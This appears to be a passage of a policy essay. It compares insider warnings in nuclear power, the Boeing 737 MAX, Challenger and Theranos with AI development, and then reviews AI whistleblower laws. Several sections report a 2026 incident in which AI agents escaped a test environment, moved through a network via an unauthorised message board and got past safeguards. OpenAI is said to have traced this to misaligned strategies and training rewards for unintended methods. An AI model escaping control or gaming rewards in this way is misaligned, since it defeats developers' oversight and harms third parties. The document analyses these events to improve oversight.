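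By summer 2003 so many reactors had stopped for inspection that the Tokyo region faced a critical electricity shortage. Yet Hanaoka points out in *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation* that the regulator didn't think the falsification had made the reactors unsafe. The false reports were at least seven years old, and routine inspections had since covered the same equipment. The reactors were shut down because nobody could trust the company's records any more, and inspectors needed to look inside for themselves.

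### Why two disclosures closed reactors

| Warning | What officials could check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pollard, 1976 | Federal criteria that allowed exceptions | Inquiry |
| General Electric engineers, 1976 | Mostly engineering judgement | Congressional hearings |
| Dunn, 1978 | No rule, and no outsider knew of it | None before the accident |
| Galatis, 1995 | The documents behind the plant's licence | Shutdowns |
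| Sugaoka, 2000 | Inspection reports, compared with equipment and a contractor's records | Shutdowns |

In the Galatis and Sugaoka cases, the company's licence already specified what it had to do or report. Officials could therefore check whether it had complied, and neither man had to persuade anyone that nuclear power was dangerous. Pollard could also cite a rule, but that rule allowed the regulator to excuse the breach.

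The breaches were also easy to check. Whether Millstone's workers moved the whole core at each refuelling was a simple question of fact. Tokyo Electric's case was harder to check because the company had destroyed evidence, but a second example and General Electric's files made up for the loss.

Finally, the regulators could act without a new law. They could refuse a licence amendment or suspend a reactor, and shutdowns for inspection were routine in the industry. This power wasn't enough by itself, since both regulators had failed to act on what they knew. In Connecticut it took an Inspector General to prompt action, and in Japan a prefecture pressed the company to do more than it had wanted to.

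### What carries over to AI training

Coxon's warning, like Minor's, concerned a whole technology and did not identify a particular machine for a regulator to inspect. Such warnings tend to leave every plant running, as the NRC's use of the word "generic" shows, because a danger common to all plants is no reason to stop one rather than another. An AI employee would do better to follow Galatis's example and show that her company broke a specific written commitment about a specific model. This would work as it did at Millstone only if the commitment were as binding as a licence, and most AI safety promises are not.

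Timing is a bigger difference between nuclear power and AI. Almost 26 months passed between Sugaoka's letter and the public admission. Galatis waited over three months for the Inspector General's statement, after years of complaining internally. These responses were slow but still useful, because reactors run for decades and the faults were still there when officials acted. An AI training run can finish in months. An inquiry as slow as the one into Tokyo Electric would end after the company had trained the model, used it internally and perhaps trained its successor.

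Reactors also shut down regularly. Japanese reactors, for example, closed every 13 months for inspection. An AI training run has no scheduled shutdowns, but a company can save a copy of the model and pause. A short pause while officials repeat a test should be less disruptive than closing a reactor, because no city loses its electricity.

California's laws left existing nuclear plants alone and barred new ones until someone solved a stated problem. A similar AI law could leave current models in service and forbid the training of stronger ones until developers met a safety condition. But California acted when utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, so the restriction did the industry little harm at the time. Frontier developers are still competing to build bigger models and would fight such a law much harder.

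A recent Japanese case shows how much easier it is for a regulator to withhold permission than to order a stop. In January 2026 the country's current nuclear regulator halted the relicensing of two reactors at the Hamaoka plant because the operator had fabricated earthquake data. A whistleblower had reportedly alerted the regulator in February 2025 (Timmer, 2026, *Japanese nuclear plant operator fabricated seismic risk data*). The delay of about eleven months put nobody at risk because the reactors were already off and couldn't restart without the regulator's approval. If a frontier AI developer needed approval before starting a training run, officials could take just as long to check an insider's evidence before training began, whereas without that requirement training would continue while they checked.

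## Warnings under delegated oversight: the Boeing 737 MAX

Requiring approval in advance helps only if the regulator hears about a problem before it decides. The Boeing 737 MAX couldn't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified its design on 8 March 2017. Within about two years, two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing employees, some of whom were supposed to represent the FAA, had questioned the software behind both crashes well before the approval, but they raised their questions with other Boeing employees.

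### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

US law makes the FAA responsible for approving new aircraft and lets it delegate much of the work. Under *delegated oversight*, a regulator lets the regulated company's own staff carry out inspection or certification. The FAA has used some form of it for more than 50 years. In the older version, the agency appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 it created a programme that delegates to whole companies. Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 "authorized representatives", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing paid these representatives, who checked designs against the regulations on the FAA's behalf.

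The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep anything novel or safety-critical. It gave Boeing 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks in 2013, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, only six of them senior, so there was roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives. Boeing's managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly to limit the number of questions the agency received. An FAA-commissioned review found that this hindered free communication about concerns.

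In 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

### How MCAS got through

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

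Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million with this one customer. Anything that made MCAS look new or difficult to handle put that money at risk. The House committee pieced together what happened next:

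- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four representatives came to know of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In June 2013 staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative concurred.
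- In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it take MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.
- In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept working against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.

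In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS until the pilots lost control. The representative had identified the main elements of this failure more than two years before the first crash.

Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because the committee's Democratic staff had about 600,000 pages of records and knew what to look for, whereas engineers designing an airliner raise many questions, most of which turn out not to matter. The 10-second test is harder to excuse. Boeing recorded it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, so somebody there thought it was important.

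The FAA also failed to use what it knew. Its test pilots in Seattle learned of the redesign in 2016 because it affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell the other FAA offices.

### Who warned of what

| Who | When | Subject | Who heard it | Before the crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing representatives | 2015 and 2016 | MCAS | Boeing colleagues | Yes |
| FAA staff unions | February 2017 | Excessive delegation | FAA management | Yes |
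| Ed Pierson | June and July 2018 | MAX production quality | The head of Boeing's 737 programme | Yes |
| Curtis Ewbank | 2019 and 2020 | Rejected safety features, scrutiny of MCAS | Boeing, the press, the Senate | No |
| Ed Pierson | December 2019 | MAX production quality | The House committee | No |
| John Barnett | 2019 | 787 production quality | The press | No |
| Sam Salehpour | 2024 | 787 production quality | The Senate | No |

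The House committee's account doesn't mention anyone warning people outside Boeing about MCAS before the first crash. The representatives' questions therefore don't count as insider alarm, even though answering to the FAA was part of their job.

Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, is the best known of those who warned Boeing beforehand, but he was worried about how workers were assembling the plane. In June 2018 he wrote to the 737's general manager that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said that the military would temporarily halt production over problems like these. By his account, the manager answered that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production.

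Listening to Pierson probably wouldn't have prevented the crashes. The faulty sensor on the first plane was a refurbished one that a mechanic had fitted in Indonesia the day before the crash. A manufacturing fault is harder to rule out for the second plane, which had no known technical trouble before its sensor failed just after take-off. But one bad sensor should never have been able to bring down an airliner, and pausing the factory would not have changed the software that allowed this.

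Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained that managers had rejected safety features because of cost, including synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that can be compared with the measured one. His complaint reached the newspapers in October 2019, after both crashes. The House committee confirmed that an engineer had proposed synthetic airspeed in 2013 and that managers refused, partly because it might have led to simulator training. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) adds Ewbank's claims that Boeing hid crew-alert flaws from the FAA and took a "slice and dice" approach to certification that prevented proper scrutiny of MCAS.

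Barnett's and Salehpour's main claims concerned the 787, though the two men are often mentioned alongside the 737 MAX. Barnett, a former quality manager, said that workers at the South Carolina factory had left metal shavings near wiring. Salehpour, a quality engineer, said that Boeing had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the plane's body. Boeing disputed both accounts. If the accounts were right, Boeing had a wider problem with quality, but the FAA couldn't have learned anything about MCAS from them.

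Unions representing the FAA's engineers and safety specialists came closest to predicting the failure of the system as a whole. A month before the agency certified the MAX, they issued a report objecting to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a profit-making company would always judge its own compliance correctly. FAA managers could easily read the report as a staffing dispute, because the unions had jobs to protect and didn't name a defect in any particular plane.

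### From the first crash to the production cap

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots in November, but deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

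On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. The grounding was an order to stop, the top rung of the response ladder, and this second MAX crash triggered it, not a whistleblower.

Insiders had more influence on the reform that followed. The House committee published its report on 16 September 2020, and a certification reform act became law on 27 December. The act required the FAA to approve each company representative individually and to assign its own advisers to communicate with them. It barred the agency from delegating work on critical design features until it had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would behave. It also gave manufacturers' employees federal whistleblower protection. The Senate committee credits five whistleblowers, including Ewbank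 and Pierson, with shaping its approach to the law, and the provisions match the complaints quite closely, which supports that account. The insiders probably improved the law, though Congress would almost certainly have passed some reform after 346 deaths even without them.

A year after the act passed, the Senate Commerce Committee found that the FAA had missed a deadline to review its own staffing, and that the Seattle office still had only 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee 1,500 representatives.

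In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA then limited production to 38 MAX planes a month. Boeing built far fewer in 2024, so the limit had little effect at first. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines. AviationPros reported that the FAA backed a further increase to 47 in May 2026. Boeing expected to reach that rate within a couple of months, according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026).

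Boeing has also regained some of its delegated powers. The FAA stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual plane is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them on alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing them for all new planes of both types. The agency seems to be keeping closer control over design. When it certified a smaller version of the MAX in August, after almost a decade of review, it stressed that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the safety-critical parts.

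### Why the warnings stayed inside Boeing

A representative who doubted MCAS had to convince colleagues who would face a redesign, a delay or a large bill for training if she was right. Senior managers on the programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Her colleagues could honestly dismiss her doubts, because Boeing had designed MCAS on the assumption that pilots would cope with a malfunction, and anyone who shared that assumption would naturally conclude that a malfunction wasn't serious.

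Representatives should have found it easy to tell the FAA about a problem, since doing so was part of their job and not a leak. But no rule required them to report a concern or an alarming test result if the design met the regulations. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with those regulations. If they are right, an employee looking for a violation to report wouldn't have found one, even though the plane was unsafe.

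It's less clear that the FAA would have acted on a warning. The review it commissioned indicated that the agency's technical staff would probably have seen the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. But an overstretched office may not be able to challenge a company that knows far more about the product. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to going to a knife fight "with Nerf weapons". The FAA's response to its own forecast of 15 more crashes also suggests that information alone might not have been enough, although refusing to certify a new plane is easier than grounding one that airlines already depend on.

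Even when an agency has the expertise, its managers may not use it. A former colleague of an FAA engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that, before the 787 entered service, the engineer had warned that its lithium battery could cause an uncontrolled fire because it had no fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the plane anyway in 2011. After two battery incidents in January 2013, it grounded the 787 and then required changes that included a steel box around the battery.

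### The defence of delegation

Aviation regulators around the world delegate oversight work to manufacturers for good reasons. The engineers who design a flight-control system usually understand it better than any official could, and a government replacing Boeing's 1,500 representatives would have to compete with manufacturers for scarce experts. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and approvals would probably take longer.

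US airlines also had a strong safety record under delegation, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* reports that the FAA more recently found "comparable production quality" whether Boeing or FAA inspectors had issued the certificates.

That comparison is encouraging, but it concerns whether workers built each plane to an approved design, at a time when Boeing knew the FAA was watching closely. It doesn't show that Boeing can be trusted to judge a new design. The long safety record also partly reflects the older system, in which the FAA chose its own representatives and talked to them directly. There is a strong case for using a company's expertise but a much weaker one for letting the company choose the experts and control what they tell the regulator, and Congress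 drew roughly this line in 2020.

### AI companies that test their own models

Frontier developers do most of the safety testing of their own models, and the White House accord leaves technical controls largely to the companies. An AI tester who finds something alarming therefore reports to managers who are trying to beat a rival, as Boeing was trying to beat Airbus. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident were in a similar position to Boeing's representatives. Companies can also change a model after testing it, as Boeing changed MCAS, and the old results may then make the new version look safer than it is.

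An AI tester is in some ways worse off than Boeing's representatives, who had a formal duty to the FAA. The FAA could remove them, though it rarely did. Nobody at an AI company holds a comparable position, because the government has no power to approve models and so can't delegate one. Aviation also has detailed standards, such as how quickly a pilot should be able to respond. Boeing's engineers could still say that MCAS broke no requirement, and an AI manager with far fewer rules to satisfy can say the same much more easily. AI companies also can't defend testing themselves by pointing to decades of safe operation.

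Other differences favour AI. Outside researchers can test a model once it is public, whereas airline pilots couldn't question MCAS because most didn't know it existed. AI staff have also been far more willing to speak publicly before a disaster. But neither advantage helps much while a model is still in training, because outsiders can't test it and few employees have seen the results.

The proposal to make AI companies report anything that weakens a claim in their national security case would cover a result like the 10-second test if it also applied to models in training. It would work even better if the person who ran the test sent the report herself. In the hypothetical Corvane case, the agency would then learn about the switched-off logs at the same time as the chief executive. The agency would still need enough engineers to understand the result, and the authority to act on it.

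## Does a warning need a disaster?

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes, more than three years after a Boeing representative first questioned MCAS. But political scientists who study how disasters change policy don't think officials always wait for deaths before acting on a warning.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. In a 1984 book, he described policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately. The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of proposed solutions, which experts may have refined for years. The politics stream includes election results, interest-group pressure and officials' sense of the public mood. A government is most likely to act when someone joins all three. Kingdon called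 the opportunity to do this a *policy window*, and it usually closes quickly.

Statistics and reports are often not enough to get officials to notice a problem. Kingdon thought problems "need a little push", which a *focusing event* can provide. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term, as *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. It affects a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will change anything.

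Many disasters don't lead to new policy. School shootings, for example, rarely do despite getting a great deal of attention, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues that such events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but don't create new policies by themselves. DeLeo and colleagues add that a window for policy change is more likely to open after several events than after one. That fits the case of the 737 MAX, which kept flying after the first crash.

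A warning is usually not a focusing event, because nothing has happened that everyone can see. Kingdon's definition was looser and included symbols that suddenly catch on, so Coxon's resignation might have qualified. But Kingdon thought symbols reinforced something already under way, which also fits the resignation, since senators had planned to resume their talks in September anyway. Warnings may contribute more to the policy stream. The 2024 insiders had asked for outside audits and whistleblower protection, and both ideas were available when officials wanted something to propose in 2026.

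The Hugging Face incident fits Birkland's definition quite well. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of AI escaping its developers' control. Lawmakers proposed bills within days that linked the problem to possible solutions, but the politics were less favourable so close to an election. In 1972 Anthony Downs described how public alarm fades once people realise what the solutions would cost, and the Senate talks roughly followed that course.

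### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They worried that it couldn't gauge the models' abilities or keep the models secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The emails became news only on 29 September 2026, in a New York Times story that Business Standard also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

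OpenAI had other chances to act. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the unauthorised message board to move through the network. Sabin reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. That excuse is weaker because two people had complained about monitoring in advance. Still, they had warned of a weakness and hadn't predicted a break-in. The June alert also worked, but people misjudged it, so better monitoring alone might not have prevented the attack.

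OpenAI treated its researchers' doubts differently after the harm. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models after its latest one got past new safeguards and reached the internet. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. These details come from a Chinese account of the Times story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). In the same account, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised that it needed to move faster.

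In November, Reuters reported a longer history of complaints in a story carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Staff feared that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, partly because anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

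Another OpenAI spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". OpenAI also said it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that its main code repository didn't contain the model weights. Some of the improvements came after the break-in. One of Reuters' sources said an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. On 2 November, the day before the Reuters story, the company announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

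OpenAI's executives may have needed a disaster, or at least a serious incident, before they listened. But this is poor evidence about governments, because officials couldn't act on emails they had never seen. William Saunders's 2024 Senate testimony is a fairer test. He said under oath that weak security would have let engineers steal OpenAI's best models, and Congress passed no law in response. By contrast, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI within about five weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

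### Stopping with and without a disaster

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is probably the most famous case of a warning that came true. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he wrote to his managers that the rubber rings sealing the rockets' joints could fail and kill a crew. On a conference call with NASA on 27 January 1986, the night before a launch in unusually cold weather, he and other engineers argued against flying. Thiokol's managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board, and no shuttle flew again until September 1988.

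Regulators acted on Erika Cheung's warning about Theranos without such a disaster. Inspectors arrived within days of her September 2015 letter to CMS, the laboratory regulator. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its laboratory's failings put patients in immediate jeopardy, and that July it revoked the company's approval. Patients had already received inaccurate results, but this harm was scattered and mostly invisible, unlike the sudden event that Birkland describes. *The Wall Street Journal* published its first exposé in October 2015, after the inspection had begun, so press coverage can't explain why inspectors went in.

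The table compares these cases with the other main ones. It lists the official action that followed each warning, whether or not the warning caused it.

| Who warned | When | Form | Harm before the response | Highest rung reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollard and the General Electric engineers | January and February 1976 | Resignations | None | Inquiry | 5 weeks |
| Dunn, before Three Mile Island | February 1978 | Internal warning | Reactor accident | Order to stop (the plant's other reactor) | 17 months |
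| Boisjoly, before *Challenger* | July 1985 | Internal memo, then a call with NASA | 7 deaths | Order to stop | 6 months |
| Peach Bottom informant | March 1987 | Tip to the regulator | None | Order to stop | 1 week |
| Williams, on tobacco | May 1994 | Leaked documents | More than 400,000 US deaths a year | Binding rules | 15 years (27 months for a rule later struck down) |
| Galatis, on Millstone | August 1995 | Petition to the regulator | None | Order to stop, in effect | Under a year |
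| Sugaoka, on Tokyo Electric | July 2000 | Letter to the regulator | None | Order to stop | Just over 2 years |
| Cheung, on Theranos | September 2015 | Letter to the regulator | Inaccurate test results | Order to stop | 10 months |
| Boeing representatives, on MCAS | December 2015 | Internal questions | 346 deaths | Order to stop | 3 years, 3 months |
| OpenAI insiders | May 2024 | Resignations and an open letter | None | Inquiry | 4 months |
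| OpenAI's two employees | Months before July 2026 | Internal emails | Hugging Face break-in | Voluntary commitments | Months |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Resignation | None after the warning | Voluntary commitments | 3 weeks |

Seven of the twelve cases ended with an order to stop, and in four of those seven there had been no disaster. A warning therefore does not always need a disaster to lead to such an order. In those four cases, an informant gave a regulator something it could check, and the regulator already had the power to order a closure.

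Two of the three warnings that came before disasters never reached a regulator in time, so they aren't evidence that a regulator would have ignored them. The third did reach a government agency, NASA, which heard the engineers' objections and could have postponed the launch, but NASA itself wanted to go ahead.

Disasters seem to matter more when a government needs new powers. Congress reformed aircraft certification after 346 deaths, but took 15 years to give the FDA authority over tobacco, which killed people steadily rather than in a single shocking event. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that the Chernobyl accident led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. There are exceptions, such as California, which restricted new nuclear plants three years before Three Mile Island. But no American agency licenses AI training runs, so an AI insider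 today is probably closer to Williams's position than to Cheung's.

### Why famous warnings mislead

The table is not a fair sample, because people forget most false warnings and have little to remember when officials avert a danger early. The warnings they remember are the ones that came true.

Suppose insiders give 100 warnings, of which 10 are right. Officials act on four of those 10 in time to prevent a disaster. They ignore the other six, and each ends in disaster. No disaster follows the 90 false warnings. Insiders were therefore right 10% of the time, and officials acted on 40% of the correct warnings. But a historian who studies famous disasters will find only the six correct warnings that were ignored, and she might conclude that insiders are nearly always right and that officials never listen. The four successes are hard to find because no disaster followed them, just as none followed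 the 90 false alarms.

The bias therefore makes insiders seem more accurate and officials less responsive than they are. It also makes engineers' doubts, such as the early questions about MCAS, seem clearer than they were.

Corporate fraud offers a more systematic set of cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended heavily on employees, the media and industry regulators, rather than mainly on investors, auditors and the SEC. In an earlier version (2007), they credited employees with revealing 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the SEC 6%.

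The earlier version also found that people and bodies with an explicit duty to detect fraud uncovered 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards. The Enron scandal, which prompted the act, may have made later detection less dependent on luck, although everyone was probably looking harder for fraud by then.

These figures show that insiders are an important source of information, but they don't measure how often insiders' warnings succeed. The study couldn't include frauds that nobody revealed, or employees whose warnings had no effect. Beri and Baker's more recent study of 30 whistleblowers has a similar limit, because researchers can usually study only whistleblowers who have become known.

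### How an earlier warning changes the aftermath

A warning that prevents nothing can still affect who takes the blame. A dated warning makes it much harder to call an accident unforeseeable, just as Yeaman's memo undercut the tobacco companies' denials. Marcus predicts that if anyone sues OpenAI over its agents, the story of the ignored emails will be "Exhibit One" and punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim to punish the defendant, will be high. He may be too confident, since the economic damage was small and a complaint about monitoring is not a forecast of an attack. But OpenAI would struggle to convince a court that nobody had noticed the problem.

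Warnings can also influence the remedy, because how people explain an event narrows the solutions they consider. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers didn't intend, to solve hard tasks.

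Stronger barriers around the models are the obvious remedy for a security problem, but misalignment may require changing the training itself. Sabin reports that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents during training for succeeding by unintended methods. The two employees had complained about monitoring, so their emails support calls for closer monitoring and outside auditors. If a leaked warning had been about the training rewards instead, a pause in training might have seemed the more natural response.

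### When the first disaster could be the last

Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These disasters recur, so a government that learns from one can prepare for the next. Governments could not learn this way from an AI catastrophe if people could not recover from it, so they would have to learn from smaller incidents beforehand.

A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the risk of waiting for an incident. Suppose there are on average nine recoverable AI incidents for every irreversible one, in random order. A government that acts after the first incident has a 1 in 10 chance of acting too late. But many incidents lead to no action. If only a third of the recoverable ones would prompt a government to act, that leaves three for every irreversible one, and the chance of acting too late rises to 1 in 4. The calculation assumes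 that the mix of incidents stays the same. Waiting is riskier if more capable models make irreversible incidents a larger share of the total.

Governments learn nothing from some recoverable incidents because the incidents never become public. When OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, neither officials nor the public knew there was anything to discuss. An insider who reveals a near miss can turn it into the kind of event Birkland describes, without anyone having to suffer a larger one. In the example, if such disclosures doubled the share of recoverable incidents that led to action, the chance of acting too late would fall from 25% to about 14%.

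## Confidential reports and public disclosure

When OpenAI's staff let a test continue on 27 June 2026 despite an alert about its agents, an employee who disagreed could have told a government agency in confidence or gone to a newspaper. The American laws and bills written for AI insiders would protect her only if she went to the agency.

### What each route can achieve

A confidential report works best when the recipient can order the activity to stop, as at Peach Bottom, Millstone, Tokyo Electric and Theranos. People who have gone public about AI have not had the same success, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because no American agency licenses AI training.

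An insider can give an agency details that might help attackers or competitors if she published them, such as exactly how a model escaped its sandbox. Her employer also has less reason to sue if she discloses those details only to the agency.

An insider's safety depends on the people she tells. Japanese officials gave Kei Sugaoka's name to Tokyo Electric, the company he was reporting. Even a careful agency may not be able to hide an insider's identity if only five people knew the information she reported.

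A public warning reaches many people who can act, so one slow or unwilling office can't block it. It can also lead the company itself to change course, as when OpenAI dropped its exit terms within about a week of the first press report. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Companies have offered some of these researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, so they have much more influence than a junior tester.

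Neither confidential reporting nor public disclosure is reliably faster. Confidential reports have taken anywhere from a week (Peach Bottom) to more than two years (Tokyo Electric) to lead to a shutdown. Public disclosures have led to apologies within days and to laws after 15 years.

The signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter wanted insiders to report confidentially first and go public if that failed. This seems the best general rule. It keeps dangerous details private while officials deal with them, and an agency that knows the insider may go public has a reason to respond. But it is hard to tell when a report has failed, because outsiders can't easily distinguish an agency that is investigating quietly from one that has lost the report. The rule therefore needs a deadline, and an exception for dangers too urgent to wait for it.

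### Whether staff trust the channels

Evidence on internal reporting is thin, and the best of it comes from other industries. Three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblower award winners had first gone to their employers, which suggests that most insiders are willing to start there. But people whose managers fix the problem don't usually win an award, so this figure can't show how often internal reports work. Boeing's 2016 survey suggests that fear of reporting was fairly common among the company's representatives.

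AIWI counted 16 cases in about a year in which AI insiders went anonymously to journalists, a route with little legal protection. These insiders may have distrusted the official channels or not known which office would handle their concerns. Nobody can compare this count with the number of successful confidential reports, since those tend to stay confidential.

Dismissals probably affect trust more than statutes do. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who, only weeks earlier, had opposed the launch of a risky product and warned about the safety of children. OpenAI said it had not dismissed her for objecting, and accused her of discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Her coworkers couldn't tell who was right, and some will have concluded that objecting is dangerous, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

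### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was written specifically for frontier developers. It prohibits them from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even when the company has broken no law.

The threshold is high. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, the risk must be that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

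- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count under the second item, however large. LawAI also worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting, because the harm a new kind of risk could do is extremely hard to estimate in advance.

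Only "covered" employees are protected when they report such a danger. They are the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court may have to decide whether that means anyone who works on information security or just part of the safety team. The law does not cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the protections look inadequate as written but that a generous interpretation by the state could make up for much of this.

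Every employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53 itself. The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The protection for reporting these violations may prove the more useful one, because it gives AI staff a written commitment with legal force, as the licence documents gave George Galatis at Millstone. The framework is a weaker commitment than a licence, though, because the company writes it and can change it if it publishes a justification.

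An employee can make a protected report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. According to the text on FindLaw, they must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. Boeing's representatives had no comparable direct channel to the board.

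An employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for the belief. LawAI points out that an employee who meets only the first standard would have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished her. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer good faith to be enough for reports generally, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

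California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat. If she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A judge can also block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff.

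### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law isn't specific to AI, but it is broader than SB 53 in some ways. LawAI notes that it covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A serious danger to one person can be enough. However, most frontier developers are headquartered in California, so many of the people with the most to report work under the narrower law.

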